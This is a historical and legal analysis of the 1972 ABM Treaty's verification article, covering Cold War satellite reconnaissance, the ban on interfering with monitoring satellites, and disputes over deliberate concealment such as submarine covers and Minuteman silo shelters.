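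Without the exception for radars used as national technical means of verification, a party might have had to give up radars it needed to observe the other's missile tests. But the exceptions depend on a radar's purpose, and the Soviet Union later defended the Krasnoyarsk radar as a space-tracking station.

### From 1968 to the implied understanding

American officials began arguing about what to call the satellites before the talks started. In a September 1968 paper, the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) proposed letting delegates say "information-gathering satellites" when they discussed verification, and using the talks to establish the idea of non-interference. They also argued for telling the public about the satellites, beginning with a lower classification for the "fact of", officials' shorthand for the fact that the United States had reconnaissance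 satellites.

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the CIA and the office of the Secretary of Defense defeated the proposal for disclosure, according to the NRO's notes. The guidance approved in May 1969 let the delegation tell its Soviet counterpart that national means included satellites, but not how well the satellites worked. In July the Director of Central Intelligence added stricter rules. Delegates were to avoid mentioning any specific intelligence source, however harmless it seemed. They could cite intelligence about Soviet weapons only if Moscow already knew that Washington had it, for example from photographs of military parades. The aim was to keep the Soviet side unsure how much the United States knew.

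NASA proposed an open satellite in the same month as the main guidance. Its administrator, Thomas Paine, sent the proposal to the heads of the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and ACDA. According to The Space Review, the paper argued that neither country would have to reveal anything about its secret satellites, and that both could claim to be using space peacefully. If a secret satellite detected a violation, the open one could provide grounds for a public accusation.

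The idea came up again when NASA offered to operate such a satellite in the "world" interest. The NRO acknowledged in its notes that the idea had once had merit, but wrote that an early agreement would leave no time to build the satellite. It also did not want what officials called a "white" satellite to become the public answer to questions about verification.

NASA's open satellite would also have needed worse cameras than HEXAGON's, because equally good ones would have shown the world what HEXAGON could do. It would therefore have missed some of what HEXAGON found, and the plan could have worked only for violations large enough to show up in the poorer photographs. That might have been enough for the silos and ABM sites of 1972.

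The talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969. The delegations soon settled on vague language by "tacit agreement", in the words of the NRO's notes. The phrase "national means of verification" became "national technical means of verification".

The third round ended on 18 December 1970. Major Harold Coyle, the NRO officer who followed the talks, reported afterwards that in informal discussions of verification the Soviet side had shown a wish to protect its own satellites. He described an implied understanding that neither side would interfere with the other's national means or practise deliberate concealment that departed from established building practices. The two sides had therefore discussed the main elements of paragraphs 2 and 3, including the exemption for existing construction practices, 17 months before the signing, but neither government had yet committed itself to them.

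Early in 1971, after reports in the French press that someone had interfered with an American satellite, America's NATO allies worried that the agreement might only imply a ban on interference, without a specific clause. The NRO had seen no sign of interference. It was concerned that people were discussing American reconnaissance in an international forum, and it asked the CIA to remind the State Department's representatives of the secrecy policy.

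### Giving up the last inspection proposals

Nixon set the American position through written instructions to the delegation. The State Department has printed all seventeen in the SALT I volume of its documentary series, *Foreign Relations of the United States*. Together with copies in other archives, they show that the American position still included a remnant of the old demand for inspection after the Soviet refusal of 1970.

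The American proposal of 4 August 1970 included a joint commission through which one party could ask for "selective" direct observation or inspection. In March 1971 Nixon allowed the delegation to discuss dropping this right, according to the paraphrase in the National Reconnaissance Office's *NSDM 102* (1971). The delegation was to discuss it informally and commit to nothing until Washington had seen the Soviet response and considered what it might get in return.

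Nixon also wanted more specific language on concealment. The National Security Council's *Further Instructions for the Strategic Arms Limitations Talks at Helsinki (SALT V)* (1971) called for the verification provision on offensive weapons to explicitly address covered facilities for naval vessels. A roof over a shipyard could hide a submarine from a satellite's camera, and submarines were among the weapons Washington most wanted to count. The signed article does not mention covered facilities.

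### The statement that Washington dropped

By early 1972 the two sides had agreed on the text of paragraph 1, but the Americans were uneasy about it. *A Relevant Issue for SALT VII, Helsinki* (1972), a National Reconnaissance Office memorandum that Coyle wrote on 16 March, explains that nobody at the talks had specifically discussed what national means consisted of or which principles of international law were "generally recognized".

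The United States had planned to fill the gap with a statement for the negotiating record. The statement repeated the substance of paragraph 1 and added that the obligation would not require changes in "current operating practices and procedures". It began with the words "It is agreed", although only the Americans were going to make it. Working-level members of the Soviet delegation had promised to remain silent, and the United States could later have treated their silence as consent.

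On 2 February the Soviet side changed its position. If the Americans made the statement, the Soviets would reply that the article was adequate as it stood and that the parties should use national means in keeping with international law. They would add that paragraph 1 needed no clarification if American use of those means was legal. This conditional wording was a problem because it would have put on record that the Soviet Union had declined to say American practices were lawful.

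The American agencies disagreed about what to do:

- The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an agreed statement that current practices were legal, and would accept a unilateral one if the Soviet side stayed silent.
- The office of the Secretary of Defense wanted to put a formal statement of their legality on the record.
- ACDA, the State Department and the CIA wanted no formal statement. If there was to be one, they thought it should apply to both agreements.

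Coyle noted a speculation that without any statement the Soviet Union might someday challenge the satellites or the ground stations in third countries.

A week later, on 23 March, Nixon told the delegation in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 158* not to make the statement on national means. He also told it to drop an earlier proposed statement on selective direct observation, which removed the last trace of inspection.

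The memorandum does not give his reasons, but a good one would have been that a government that asks for confirmation of a point and gets an evasive answer has created evidence that the point was open. By saying nothing, the United States kept the stronger argument that both sides had known about the satellites, had kept flying them, and had signed a treaty that depended on them. The Defense Department's plan would have produced a clear American statement, but most likely also an equally clear Soviet reservation.

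In the end, the United States made almost the same statement to the Senate instead. In a letter written for Nixon to send to the Senate, the State Department said that paragraph 1 does not require changes in operating practices for national technical means, so the Senate could consider the treaty on that understanding. The letter is good evidence of what the American government thought it had signed, but the Soviet Union had not agreed to that interpretation.

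### What the euphemism cost

The vague phrase "national technical means of verification" let both governments stay silent about reconnaissance satellites, as they had come to do during the 1960s. American policy in 1969 was still to avoid a confrontation over the subject. The phrase was not meant to hide American satellites from Moscow, since Soviet leaders had known about them for years.

The ABM Treaty needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and senators could not sensibly approve limits without knowing how the government would check them. But the National Reconnaissance Office wanted the hearings to put as little "spotlight" as possible on its programme. In its notes, the office asked how likely it was that key members of Congress would keep the discussions low-profile and closed to the press. It also said that Congress should have a "meaningful review" of the terms. It is hard to see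 how the public could have followed a review that was closed to the press.

The administration told the Senate that the treaty protected satellites used for verification, while still refusing to say that the United States had any. The State Department wrote in its letter that paragraph 2 would, for example, prohibit interference with "a satellite in orbit used for verification".

By then the satellites were barely secret. President Lyndon Johnson had said in 1967 that photography from space showed how many missiles the enemy had, and newspapers printed it. The journalist Philip Klass published a book about the satellites in 1971. But Perry complained in 1977 that unofficial published estimates of what the equipment could do varied wildly, because writers had little hard information and ran little risk of being challenged. He thought the best-known accounts mostly confused readers who had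 no inside knowledge.

Because of this secrecy, supporters of the treaties could not publish photographs showing how well satellites counted silos, and sceptics could not publish the warnings about cloud and gaps in coverage that NRO officers were circulating in secret. The public therefore had to take the government's word that verification worked.

President Jimmy Carter partly ended the policy on 1 October 1978, in a speech at the Kennedy Space Center. He acknowledged that the United States used photographic reconnaissance satellites to monitor arms control agreements, and said that they had become an important stabilising factor in world affairs. His government was then negotiating SALT II, which he would have to defend to the Senate. But Carter released no photographs and did not say how sharp they were, and the government kept the existence of the NRO secret until 1992.

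### Whether the treaties made reconnaissance lawful

Writers on the period often say that the 1972 agreements "legitimised" satellite reconnaissance, which is largely true between the two parties. A Soviet jurist had called it unlawful in 1960, but twelve years later his government signed two agreements that could not work without it. Reviving the old objection would have been very awkward for Moscow while still relying on the same article to protect its own satellites.

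The article did not create a general right to watch under international law, because a treaty does not bind states that have not joined it. China, for example, had not accepted its terms. The article also covers monitoring only for the purpose of verifying compliance with the treaty. A HEXAGON satellite photographed silos, airfields and factories on the same strip of film, and paragraph 1 leaves unclear whether its permission extends to the airfields and factories. The arrangement was also not permanent, and a right that came only from these texts would have ended with them.

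Customary international law binds every state without a treaty. It arises when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. The 1972 agreements are useful evidence for a customary rule permitting satellite reconnaissance, because the two countries with the most reconnaissance satellites, one of them formerly the leading objector, agreed to use them in keeping with general principles of law. That wording makes most sense if both thought those principles already allowed satellite reconnaissance.

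The exchange of February 1972 suggests otherwise. Washington was ready to say that current practices were lawful, but the Soviet side would not even promise to stay silent. It was willing to tolerate American satellites as part of a bargain that protected its own, without accepting that every state has a right to photograph every other. The agencies that wanted the statement evidently did not think the text alone had settled the question.

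Later practice did more to establish a general rule than the treaties could. Other countries launched reconnaissance satellites, and states went on photographing one another from orbit without asking permission. But the principles on observing the Earth from space that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1986 cover only natural resources, land use and the environment, not military reconnaissance.

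In 1972 the lack of a general rule was not a serious problem for the United States. The Soviet Union was the only other country that had tested an anti-satellite weapon, so its promise not to interfere was the one the United States needed.

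## The ban on interfering with the other side's monitoring

The Soviet promise is in paragraph 2 of Article XII, and the United States made the same promise in return. The promise covers national technical means only while they operate in accordance with paragraph 1. Because paragraph 1 refers to international law and to checking compliance, a party breaks paragraph 2 only when four things are true:

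- It interferes with a piece of equipment.
- The equipment is part of the other party's national technical means.
- The other party is operating it lawfully.
- The other party is using it to verify compliance with the treaty.

In 1972 the State Department gave the example of an orbiting satellite used for verification, which fairly clearly meets the last three conditions. A U-2 flight over Siberia would not meet them because it would be unlawful, so the Soviet Union could have shot the plane down without breaking the treaty.

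The treaty does not define interference or require that it cause lasting damage. A party that blocks a satellite's view for ten minutes has interfered with the satellite, at least if those ten minutes mattered for checking compliance with the treaty.

It is less clear whether the interference has to be deliberate. Paragraph 3 forbids only "deliberate" concealment, but paragraph 2 omits the word and could be read to cover accidents. Article XIII suggests otherwise, because it lists "unintended interference" as a subject for the Standing Consultative Commission, separately from questions of compliance. The State Department's letter also described Article XII as prohibiting "intentional interference". The two articles fit together best if accidental interference is a problem for the parties to fix and only deliberate interference is a violation.

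This distinction could be useful to diplomats. If a powerful radar disrupted a passing satellite, the satellite's government could raise the matter as an accident, and the other government could change how it operated the radar without admitting wrongdoing.

Paragraph 2 restrains only the other party. The CIA monitored the Soviet Union from a mountain in Iran and added a new dome there in the last days of the Shah's rule. The Space Review's *Lazy Cat on a mountaintop* recounts that the Shah fell before the dome was in operation and that the CIA hastily abandoned the site. The United States lost a good listening post without any Soviet interference.

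### Destroying, jamming and dazzling

| Act | Effect on the satellite | Does it break paragraph 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying it | Permanent loss | Yes |
| Burning out its sensor with a laser | Permanent loss of its pictures | Yes |
| Dazzling it with a bright light | Loss of pictures while the light is on | Yes, if it spoils pictures needed for verification |
| Jamming it with radio noise | Loss of signals while the jammer transmits | Yes, if it blocks signals needed for verification |
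| Measuring its distance with a weak laser | Little or none | No |
| Building an anti-satellite weapon, or testing it on one's own target | None | No |

The table covers deliberate acts against a satellite that is lawfully checking the treaty. In practice, jamming and dazzling are the hardest acts to deal with, because the satellite works normally again afterwards and its operators may not know what happened. A party can also turn on a laser only when a satellite passes over one missile site, which hides the site and makes the act concealment as well as interference.

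A laser that dazzles a satellite differs from one that measures its distance mainly in brightness. American officials were studying the effects of such light before they signed the treaty. In September 1971 a secret cable, *Laser Illuminated Satellite Vehicle Photographic Experiment* (1971), requested a plan to shine a laser at one of America's own CORONA satellites. While the satellite was still taking photographs, the light would be weak enough for the camera to record it. After the second film capsule came down, the operators could try stronger light and look for destructive effects such as heating.

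Neither party had to give up its anti-satellite weapons. A State Department compliance report published in July 1979, and reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), addressed the claim that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty by developing such a weapon. The department answered that the agreements did not prohibit development. It said that using the weapon against American national technical means would be a violation, but that this had not happened.

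An American study from the mid-1970s, quoted in The Space Review, described the Soviet anti-satellite weapon as an interceptor that entered orbit on a modified SS-9 missile, approached its target and exploded into fragments. It could reach an altitude of 2,500 nautical miles, far above the American camera satellites. On a larger rocket, it could have reached 19,300 nautical miles, where missile-warning satellites flew. The study also listed a probable high-power laser on the ground.

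The ABM Treaty itself allowed another weapon that could attack satellites, the nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow. A missile built to destroy warheads in space can also be aimed at a satellite.

### Satellites with more than one use

Paragraph 2 protects equipment used to verify the treaty, but it is unclear whether that protection covers equipment also used for targeting. For example, a photograph used to count Soviet silos also shows American war planners where to aim.

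On a narrow reading, the ban protects a satellite only while it is checking compliance, so a party could dazzle it over an aircraft factory that no treaty limited. On a broader reading, the ban protects any satellite that helps with verification, wherever it is in its orbit. The broader reading is more workable because nobody on the ground can tell why a camera is taking a particular picture. The distinction hardly matters for destruction, because a party cannot destroy a satellite's military function without also destroying its ability to verify compliance.

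The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that the arms treaties protected only national technical means, which left out military satellites for weather, communications and navigation, including the Global Positioning System (GPS). A communications satellite that relays reconnaissance pictures to the ground is a borderline case. It is arguably part of the monitoring system, because the camera satellite may be useless without it.

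No company sold detailed satellite photographs in 1972, but today a government can buy them and use them to check a treaty. Paragraph 1 refers to means "at its disposal", which supports the argument that a hired satellite counts. But paragraph 2 protects the other party's *national* technical means, and a company's satellite does not become national because a government buys its photographs. The argument is stronger if the government controls where the satellite points than if it is one of hundreds of customers. It would be better for a new agreement to settle this in its text, perhaps by protecting any satellite that a party has named in advance.

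The treaty has no exception for war, and the State Department's letter does not mention the subject. If the two parties had fought a third country, the clause would presumably have continued to apply between them. If they had fought each other, each would have had strong military reasons to attack the other's reconnaissance satellites, and neither would likely have waited out the six months' notice for withdrawal. The clause is therefore best understood as a rule for peacetime and crises.

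Opinions about attacking satellites have also changed since then. *Antisatellite Warfare without Nuclear Risk*, from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, explains that the Cold War superpowers regarded satellites for warning and verification as protected because they made deterrence more stable. As satellites became part of ordinary military operations, including targeting, strategists began to consider attacking them in a conventional war.

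### Reports of interference

The French press reports of early 1971 that someone had interfered with an American satellite came before the treaty. The NRO found no evidence of interference. According to The Space Review, two events in late 1970 appear to have contributed to the story. In October, the Soviet Union carried out anti-satellite tests with its own satellites, Cosmos 373, 374 and 375, and news of the tests leaked. In November, a rocket malfunction left the first American Defense Support Program satellite, which was meant to detect missile launches, in the wrong orbit.

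A more alarming case began on 18 October 1975, when an infrared sensor on a missile-warning satellite over the Indian Ocean picked up intense radiation from the western Soviet Union. The trade magazine *Aviation Week*, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Blinding Satellites* (2004), reported that the radiation was 10 to 1,000 times as strong as that from an ICBM launch. There were five such incidents in the following weeks, at least one of which lasted more than four hours. In November, sensors on two other Air Force satellites had similar trouble. Nobody knew of any permanent damage.

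Many people in the Defense Department at first suspected a laser. But Donald Rumsfeld, the new secretary of defence, played down the idea, and the Pentagon then attributed the incidents to broken gas pipelines. The State Department gave the same explanation in 1979, saying that several large fires had caused the incidents and that American monitoring had not been impaired. The Christian Science Monitor's *US laser mirrors to Moscow* later described a pipeline fire as the widely accepted cause.

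The explanation is plausible, because a missile-warning satellite has to be extremely sensitive to heat and a burning pipeline easily accounts for radiation that lasted for hours. It would have been strange to test a secret weapon for four hours at a time in view of the satellite most likely to detect it. The American government never raised the incidents with Moscow.

If it had been a laser, the United States would still have had to show that the satellite was used for verification, since its main purpose was to warn of an attack. A separate US–Soviet agreement from September 1971 fit the case better because it required each side to notify the other of signs of interference with its missile-warning systems if those signs could create a risk of nuclear war.

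Two later allegations have never been established. One appeared in UPI (1988), where unnamed sources in American intelligence and the aerospace industry claimed that a Soviet laser had permanently damaged a KENNEN (KH-11) satellite in 1978. This conflicts with the State Department's July 1979 statement that no attack on American national technical means had occurred. Anonymous sources speaking ten years later are weak evidence, but the government had good reason to hide damage to its newest reconnaissance satellite.

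The other allegation was that the Soviet Union was jamming satellites that monitored its missile tests, which the *Washington Times* and *Defense Daily* reported in June 1984. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* (1984) repeated the reports and added that defence and intelligence officials had confirmed them. The jamming reportedly began in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and coincided with missile tests. If the reports were true, the jamming was a clear breach, because it blocked the collection of telemetry when it was available.

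However, the Heritage Foundation was campaigning for the United States to test its own anti-satellite weapon, and it named none of the officials. In January 1984, after the jamming had supposedly started, President Ronald Reagan sent Congress a list of seven Soviet violations that included encrypted telemetry but not jamming. The Heritage paper also counted encryption as interference, although encrypting a signal leaves the other side's receiver working and fits better under the ban on concealment.

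The United States faced a similar accusation. As relations with Moscow improved at the end of the Cold War, American operators in Hawaii were still bouncing lasers off Soviet spy satellites that tried to observe missile launches from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Despite Thaw, U.S. Continues ‘Hosing’ of Soviet Satellites* called this a deliberate attempt to blind the satellites temporarily. Officials said the lasers were harmlessly measuring the satellites' distance by timing the returning pulses. An outsider would need to know how bright the beam was at the satellite to tell which account was right.

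### Why governments were slow to complain

By July 1979 the United States had raised eight questions about Soviet compliance in the Standing Consultative Commission, and the Soviet Union had raised six matters. Two of the American questions concerned concealment, but neither side had complained of interference. This is good evidence that neither government thought interference was a major problem in the 1970s. Some may still have occurred, since governments sometimes preferred not to complain.

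The Space Review describes an incident in which a Soviet ABM radar near Moscow illuminated a low-flying American satellite whose purpose was to intercept radar signals. The State Department wanted to protest, but the NRO objected because a protest would reveal that the satellite had collected data from the radar. The beam may therefore have been useful to the NRO. American operators also suspected attempts at interference on other occasions.

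Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Commission could discuss sensitive matters without exposing intelligence sources. He gave the example of a complaint about a radar in the SA-5 air-defence system. The United States had suspected that the radar was tracking ballistic missiles during tests. The Soviet side denied any violation, but the activity stopped shortly after the complaint.

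Graybeal was defending an institution he had helped to run, but the example supports him. Interference may still be harder to raise than a suspicious test. To show that someone has jammed a satellite, a government may have to reveal which signals the satellite was collecting and how well it normally receives them, which is information the jammer would want.

The Commission worked in private and had no power to punish, so enforcement depended on reciprocity. If one side attacked the other's satellites, it could expect to lose its own satellites or the treaty. This threat works only if the victim notices the interference, knows who caused it, and can respond in a way that harms the other side. The 1975 incidents show how hard it can be to establish the cause.

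Washington also depended on satellites more than Moscow did, since Moscow could learn from the American press. A purely retaliatory exchange might therefore have hurt Washington more. But Soviet negotiators wanted protection for their own satellites in 1970, which suggests that Moscow also had something to lose.

### Banning the weapons as well

Richard Garwin, an American physicist who advised the government on weapons, thought a promise not to interfere was not enough. According to Garwin, Pike and Velikov, in *Space weapons*, he and the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote a petition in February 1983 that called for a ban on all weapons in space. They also wanted the space-faring nations to prohibit damage to "satellites of any nation". This would have gone much further than paragraph 2, because it would have protected satellites whatever their purpose, including those of countries outside the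 arms treaties.

The main argument for banning the weapons is that a party with a tested interceptor can break its promise within hours, even after keeping it for years. It would most likely do so in a crisis, when the other side most needs to see what is happening. A party without such a weapon must first build and test one, which takes time and gives the other side warning.

A ban would also have protected the rest of the ABM Treaty. Hitting a satellite and hitting a missile warhead in space require similar sensors and guidance. The treaty allowed tests against satellites, so a party could learn a good deal about missile defence from them.

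Critics could reply that such a ban would be hard to verify. A satellite that manoeuvres close to others to inspect them can also ram them, a jammer is a radio transmitter, and a laser can sit inside an ordinary building. A ban on tests would be easier to verify than a ban on possession, because radar can detect an interceptor approaching and destroying a target. But a state could still keep weapons it had already tested, which in 1984 would have favoured the Soviet Union. The Heritage Foundation counted at least 18 tests of the Soviet interceptor, while the new American weapon had not yet been tested in space.

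The Soviet Union announced a moratorium on anti-satellite weapons tests in 1983, on condition that other countries also refrained. In May 1984 the House of Representatives voted to prohibit American tests in space. The Heritage Foundation wanted the tests to go ahead, arguing that a halt would leave the United States permanently behind. American officials had disagreed about these weapons since the start of the space age. According to War on the Rocks, the National Security Council called for vigorous research on them less than six months after Sputnik, while other officials wanted to keep space safe for reconnaissance.

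The other reply to Garwin is that mutual dependence already restrained both sides. *Weapons in Space* (Garwin, 1981) does include deterrence among the ways to control actions against space systems, alongside countermeasures and steps that states could take alone or by agreement.

Mutual dependence explains peacetime restraint well. Each side gained more from watching the other than it could have gained from briefly blinding it, and the public record contains no proven attack on a monitoring satellite during the 1970s. Mutual dependence is less likely to restrain the two sides at the start of a war, when one might accept the loss of its own satellites to deprive its enemy of better ones. Garwin's argument is strongest in that situation, but it was never tested during the Cold War.

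### Threats to satellites today

On 15 November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris. *Russia's Anti-Satellite Weapons* (Sankaran, 2022) describes such weapons as an answer to American superiority in air and space. If Russian leaders believe that the United States depends more on its satellites than Russia does, the threat of both sides losing satellites will deter them less. Debris can also unintentionally hit any country's monitoring satellites.

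The United States announced in 2022 that it would not carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched directly from Earth. In *The U.S. ASAT Test Ban*, Lambakis (2022) points out that the pledge does not bind Russia or China and does not cover jammers or lasers. Jammers and lasers are the weapons best suited to interfering with a satellite briefly and deniably.

More countries now pose a threat to satellites as well. *NATO's space deterrence in the dual-use technology era* (Christopoulos, 2025) lists anti-satellite weapons among the capabilities that both Russia and China have expanded. According to FPRI's *Nuclear weapons in space* (2025), Russia is reportedly experimenting with a nuclear-armed satellite. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many countries' satellites, including Russia's own.

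FPRI also notes that private companies now have hundreds of satellites photographing the Earth. In the 1970s, losing a single HEXAGON could have left a gap of months in American coverage. An attacker today would have to disable many satellites to cause such a gap, so destroying them one at a time is less attractive. Having more satellites does not help much, however, against a jammer or laser that protects one site whenever a satellite passes overhead. Commercial images are useful for checking a treaty only if its parties trust them and the companies keep selling them.

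## The ban on deliberate concealment

A party can defeat a camera satellite without touching it by putting a roof over whatever it wants to hide. Article XII(3) of the ABM Treaty, which is also Article V(3) of the Interim Agreement, forbids "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means", but exempts the parties' existing ways of building and repairing their weapons.

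### What the paragraph forbids

"Deliberate" has to refer to the purpose of a cover. Covers are always built intentionally, so the word would exclude nothing if that were all it meant. A camouflage net is deliberate concealment, but a shed that keeps snow off wet concrete is not, even if it blocks a camera just as completely.

To be banned, a measure must also impede verification, but it need not prevent it. In the July 1979 report that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reprinted, the State Department wrote that Soviet concealment had not "prevented" verification, though it might later "impede" it. That leaves out covers that slow analysts down without stopping them, which paragraph 3 also forbids if their purpose is to conceal.

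The ban protected only verification of the agreement itself. The Interim Agreement did not limit bombers, so the Soviet Union could have kept all its bombers indoors. Ordinary military secrecy remained lawful, and neither party had to help the other by leaving equipment outdoors or announcing what it was building.

To show that a cover is illegal, a government has to show that a limit applies to whatever is underneath, and the cover may prevent it from knowing whether one does.

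Article XIII lets the Standing Consultative Commission consider unintended interference but does not mention unintended concealment. The State Department told Nixon in 1972 that the Commission could consider questions of concealment anyway, and the negotiators of SALT II later added unintended concealment to its duties.

### The habits of 1972 as a baseline

Under the second sentence of paragraph 3, neither party had to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". "Current" meant at the time of signing in May 1972. A shipyard that already assembled submarines under a roof could keep the roof, even if it hid the hulls completely.

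The exemption protected both sides. American shipyards also used covers, and American crews had been putting shelters over missile silos since 1962. But it mattered more to the Soviet Union, which hid more. Sidney Graybeal, the former American commissioner, told the Senate committee that the Soviet Union regarded secrecy as a national asset and expected something in return for giving up any significant part of it. In 1972 the United States used paragraph 3 to try to stop that secrecy from growing, without asking the Soviet Union to give up what it already had.

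The exemption covers building, assembling, converting and overhauling weapons but does not mention testing, deploying or storing them. It would not protect a camouflage net over a launcher in the field, even if the army had used such nets for years.

The greater difficulty was that neither side had written down its practices. If American analysts had noticed a roof over part of a Soviet shipyard in 1974, Moscow could have replied that the yard had always worked this way. To refute this, the United States would have needed clear photographs from before May 1972 that showed workers assembling hulls in the open. It might have had none, because of cloud or because no satellite had photographed that yard in detail. And if the yard really had covered its hulls in 1972, the old photographs would have shown little except a roof.

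Whether a practice has changed also depends on how broadly it is described. A roof at a new yard is a change if the practice is that one particular yard covers its hulls, but not if the practice is that Soviet yards in general do. The text does not settle which description is correct, and a party accused of concealment will naturally choose the broader one.

### The American statement on submarines

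On 20 May 1972, six days before the signing, the American delegation emphasised the importance of the provisions of Article V, "including in particular their application to fitting out or berthing submarines", according to the agreed and unilateral statements published with the Interim Agreement. Fitting out means installing equipment once the hull is in the water, and berthing means keeping the submarine at a pier. The American government published the statement under the heading "Covered Facilities". Nixon had wanted explicit treaty language on this subject a year earlier.

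These two stages mattered because a finished submarine has to leave the building hall. A yard could lawfully keep hiding hull sections, and satellites could still count the submarines if the yard then left them in the open. If the yard also roofed its piers, a submarine might go uncounted until it put to sea.

Once the Soviet Union had more than 740 submarine launchers, it had to start dismantling an old launcher for each new one when the new submarine began sea trials. In 1975 American intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to report six launchers above 740, although they had noted that one more submarine might have begun trials. The Soviet Union reported 23 above 740, and the analysts concluded that this figure was right.

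A similar argument arose three years later. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) cited intelligence sources who counted 64 Soviet missile submarines at sea, two more than the ceiling. The administration answered that the additional boats did not count yet because they had not undergone sea trials. An outsider can judge this answer only by seeing submarines at the pier.

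The 20 May statement on submarines did not bind the Soviet Union, because a state takes on a treaty obligation by consenting to it. The published record lists the statement as unilateral and includes no Soviet reply. By contrast, when the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, stated on 26 May that a "significant" increase in the dimensions of a silo meant more than 10–15 percent, his counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, replied that this corresponded to the Soviet understanding. The governments listed that exchange as a common understanding.

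Earlier that year, American officials had hoped to treat Soviet silence on a different statement as consent. Graybeal warned senators in 1979 against reading silence as consent, arguing that a party that stays silent keeps the most freedom to act later. The submarine statement itself was also weak. It stressed that Article V was important, which Moscow could accept, but did not say that a roof over a pier would violate it. Soviet officials could still have argued that fitting out was part of construction and that their covers were an existing practice.

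Such statements also did little to restrain Moscow on missile size. The Interim Agreement prohibited converting silos for light missiles into silos for modern heavy ones, but the two sides could not agree on what counted as heavy. The United States therefore declared that it would treat a missile as heavy if it was significantly larger than the largest existing light missile. That was the Soviet SS-11, with a volume of 69 cubic metres by the Heritage Foundation's figures. The Soviet Union replaced it with the SS-19, at about 100 cubic metres, and the State Department conceded that this did not violate the agreement.

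A unilateral statement could even help the other side. The United States had declared that it would not object to air-defence radars that monitored missile tests for safety or measurement. When it complained about the SA-5 radar, Soviet officials cited that declaration. Robert Buchheim, Graybeal's successor on the Commission, still thought such statements useful for conveying what the United States had in mind, as long as nobody in Washington mistook them for obligations.

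### The growth of Soviet concealment in 1974

The Soviet Union had been hiding parts of its strategic weapons programmes since the 1960s, and American intelligence saw the practice increase substantially during 1974. The most detailed official account is a paper that the Defense Department drafted for Congress. In *SALT Compliance*, the White House official James Connor (1976) returned the paper for action with a note from President Gerald Ford, who thought it "may answer responsible critics".

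The United States raised the matter at a special session of the Commission in January and February 1975. It gave three examples of an expanding pattern and proposed that the Soviet side stop. Each example raised a different difficulty under paragraph 3.

| What the United States saw | Limit it might affect | Difficulty with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment at missile test ranges, apparently for a new mobile ICBM | None on mobile ICBMs as such | The Interim Agreement left these missiles out |
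| A cover over equipment at an ABM test range | Bans on testing certain kinds of ABM system | The United States had to know what the equipment was |
| Covers over hull sections of missile submarines | Ceilings on submarines and their launchers | The exemption for existing construction practices |

The Soviet side replied that none of the examples violated either agreement and that no pattern of concealment was expanding. It said its submarine yards were following past practice and pointed to the extensive covers at American yards that built missile submarines. That was a good answer under the exemption if the claim about past practice was true.

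By April 1975 American analysts had concluded that some of the earlier practices had stopped and that concealment no longer appeared to be expanding, though it could still have continued at the same level. The United States closed the discussion and warned that it would keep watching. The timing suggests that the complaint had some effect, but a country may also remove a cover at a test range because its tests are over.

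The two governments never agreed on whether any of this had broken the rule. The Defense Department told Congress that the practices had not violated specific provisions but could have become substantial threats to American security if nobody had challenged them.

Timing can sometimes show why equipment is covered. If soldiers covered it only when a high-resolution satellite was due, that would be about the best evidence of purpose an outsider could get, because covers meant to protect against the weather would not follow the satellite's schedule. It still would not prove a violation unless a limit applied to the equipment. And a government that presented such evidence would show the other side how well its evasions were working.

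### A net over a test silo

In early 1977 American intelligence saw a large net over an ICBM launcher that workers were converting at a Soviet test range. The United States objected that the net could hide an increase in the silo's dimensions beyond the agreed 10–15 percent. It added that such covers would reduce the trust on which the limits depended.

The Soviet side answered that the Interim Agreement did not apply to the activity. The State Department's account does not give the Soviet reasons, but the 1972 texts support a respectable argument for this position. The freeze on new launchers did not include those for testing and training. A separate understanding restricted their number and allowed conversion at test ranges only for testing and training, but it did not mention their size. The best American reply would have been that engineers usually try out a larger missile at a test range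 first, so an enlarged silo would appear there first.

The Soviet side then took the net down without changing its legal position. The negotiations may have helped, since the United States had first raised the issue of the net in the SALT II talks, where the two sides were already discussing rules on concealment. A government trying to conclude a new treaty has a reason to settle a dispute when it gives up little by doing so.

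### The shelters over Minuteman silos

The Soviet Union also complained, about the shelters that American crews put over silos for Minuteman, the main American ICBM, during construction and modernisation. This complaint fitted paragraph 3 better than most of the American ones. From 1962 to 1972 the shelters covered either 300 or 700 square feet. In 1973, according to the State Department, crews strengthening the silos began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, or 250 square metres. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks depending on the weather.

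The Soviet Union protested through diplomatic channels in 1973 and in the Commission in January 1975. It argued that the shelters hid activities from its national technical means and that the United States should stop using them immediately. The United States replied that the shelters were there to protect the work. In the paper that Connor returned, the Defense Department explained that crews needed suitable conditions for curing concrete and for some welding.

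The explanation is believable, but to accept it the Soviet side had to trust what the Americans said about their own motives. The United States was less willing to accept Soviet explanations for their own covers.

The exemption did not settle the matter either, because it depended on how the existing practice was defined. The United States had been putting shelters over silos during building work for ten years, but those shelters had measured up to 700 square feet, and the new ones were nearly four times that size. The Defense Department dated the new design to 1972 and counted eight shelters, while the State Department dated it to 1973. The date matters because a shelter in use before the signing would have had a much better claim to be a current practice than one introduced the following year.

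In early 1977 the two sides confirmed that neither should use silo shelters that impeded verification. The United States then made its shelters almost 50 percent smaller, but they were still about twice as large as the biggest of the older shelters. The Soviet Union said the smaller shelters still hindered its monitoring, and the United States answered that no further action was necessary.

The dispute ended for a different reason. In November 1978, during the SALT II talks, Soviet negotiators asked how they could distinguish silos for Minuteman II, which carried one warhead, from those for Minuteman III, which carried several, and said the shelters made this harder. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, almost six years after the first protest, but never accepted that they had been deliberate concealment.

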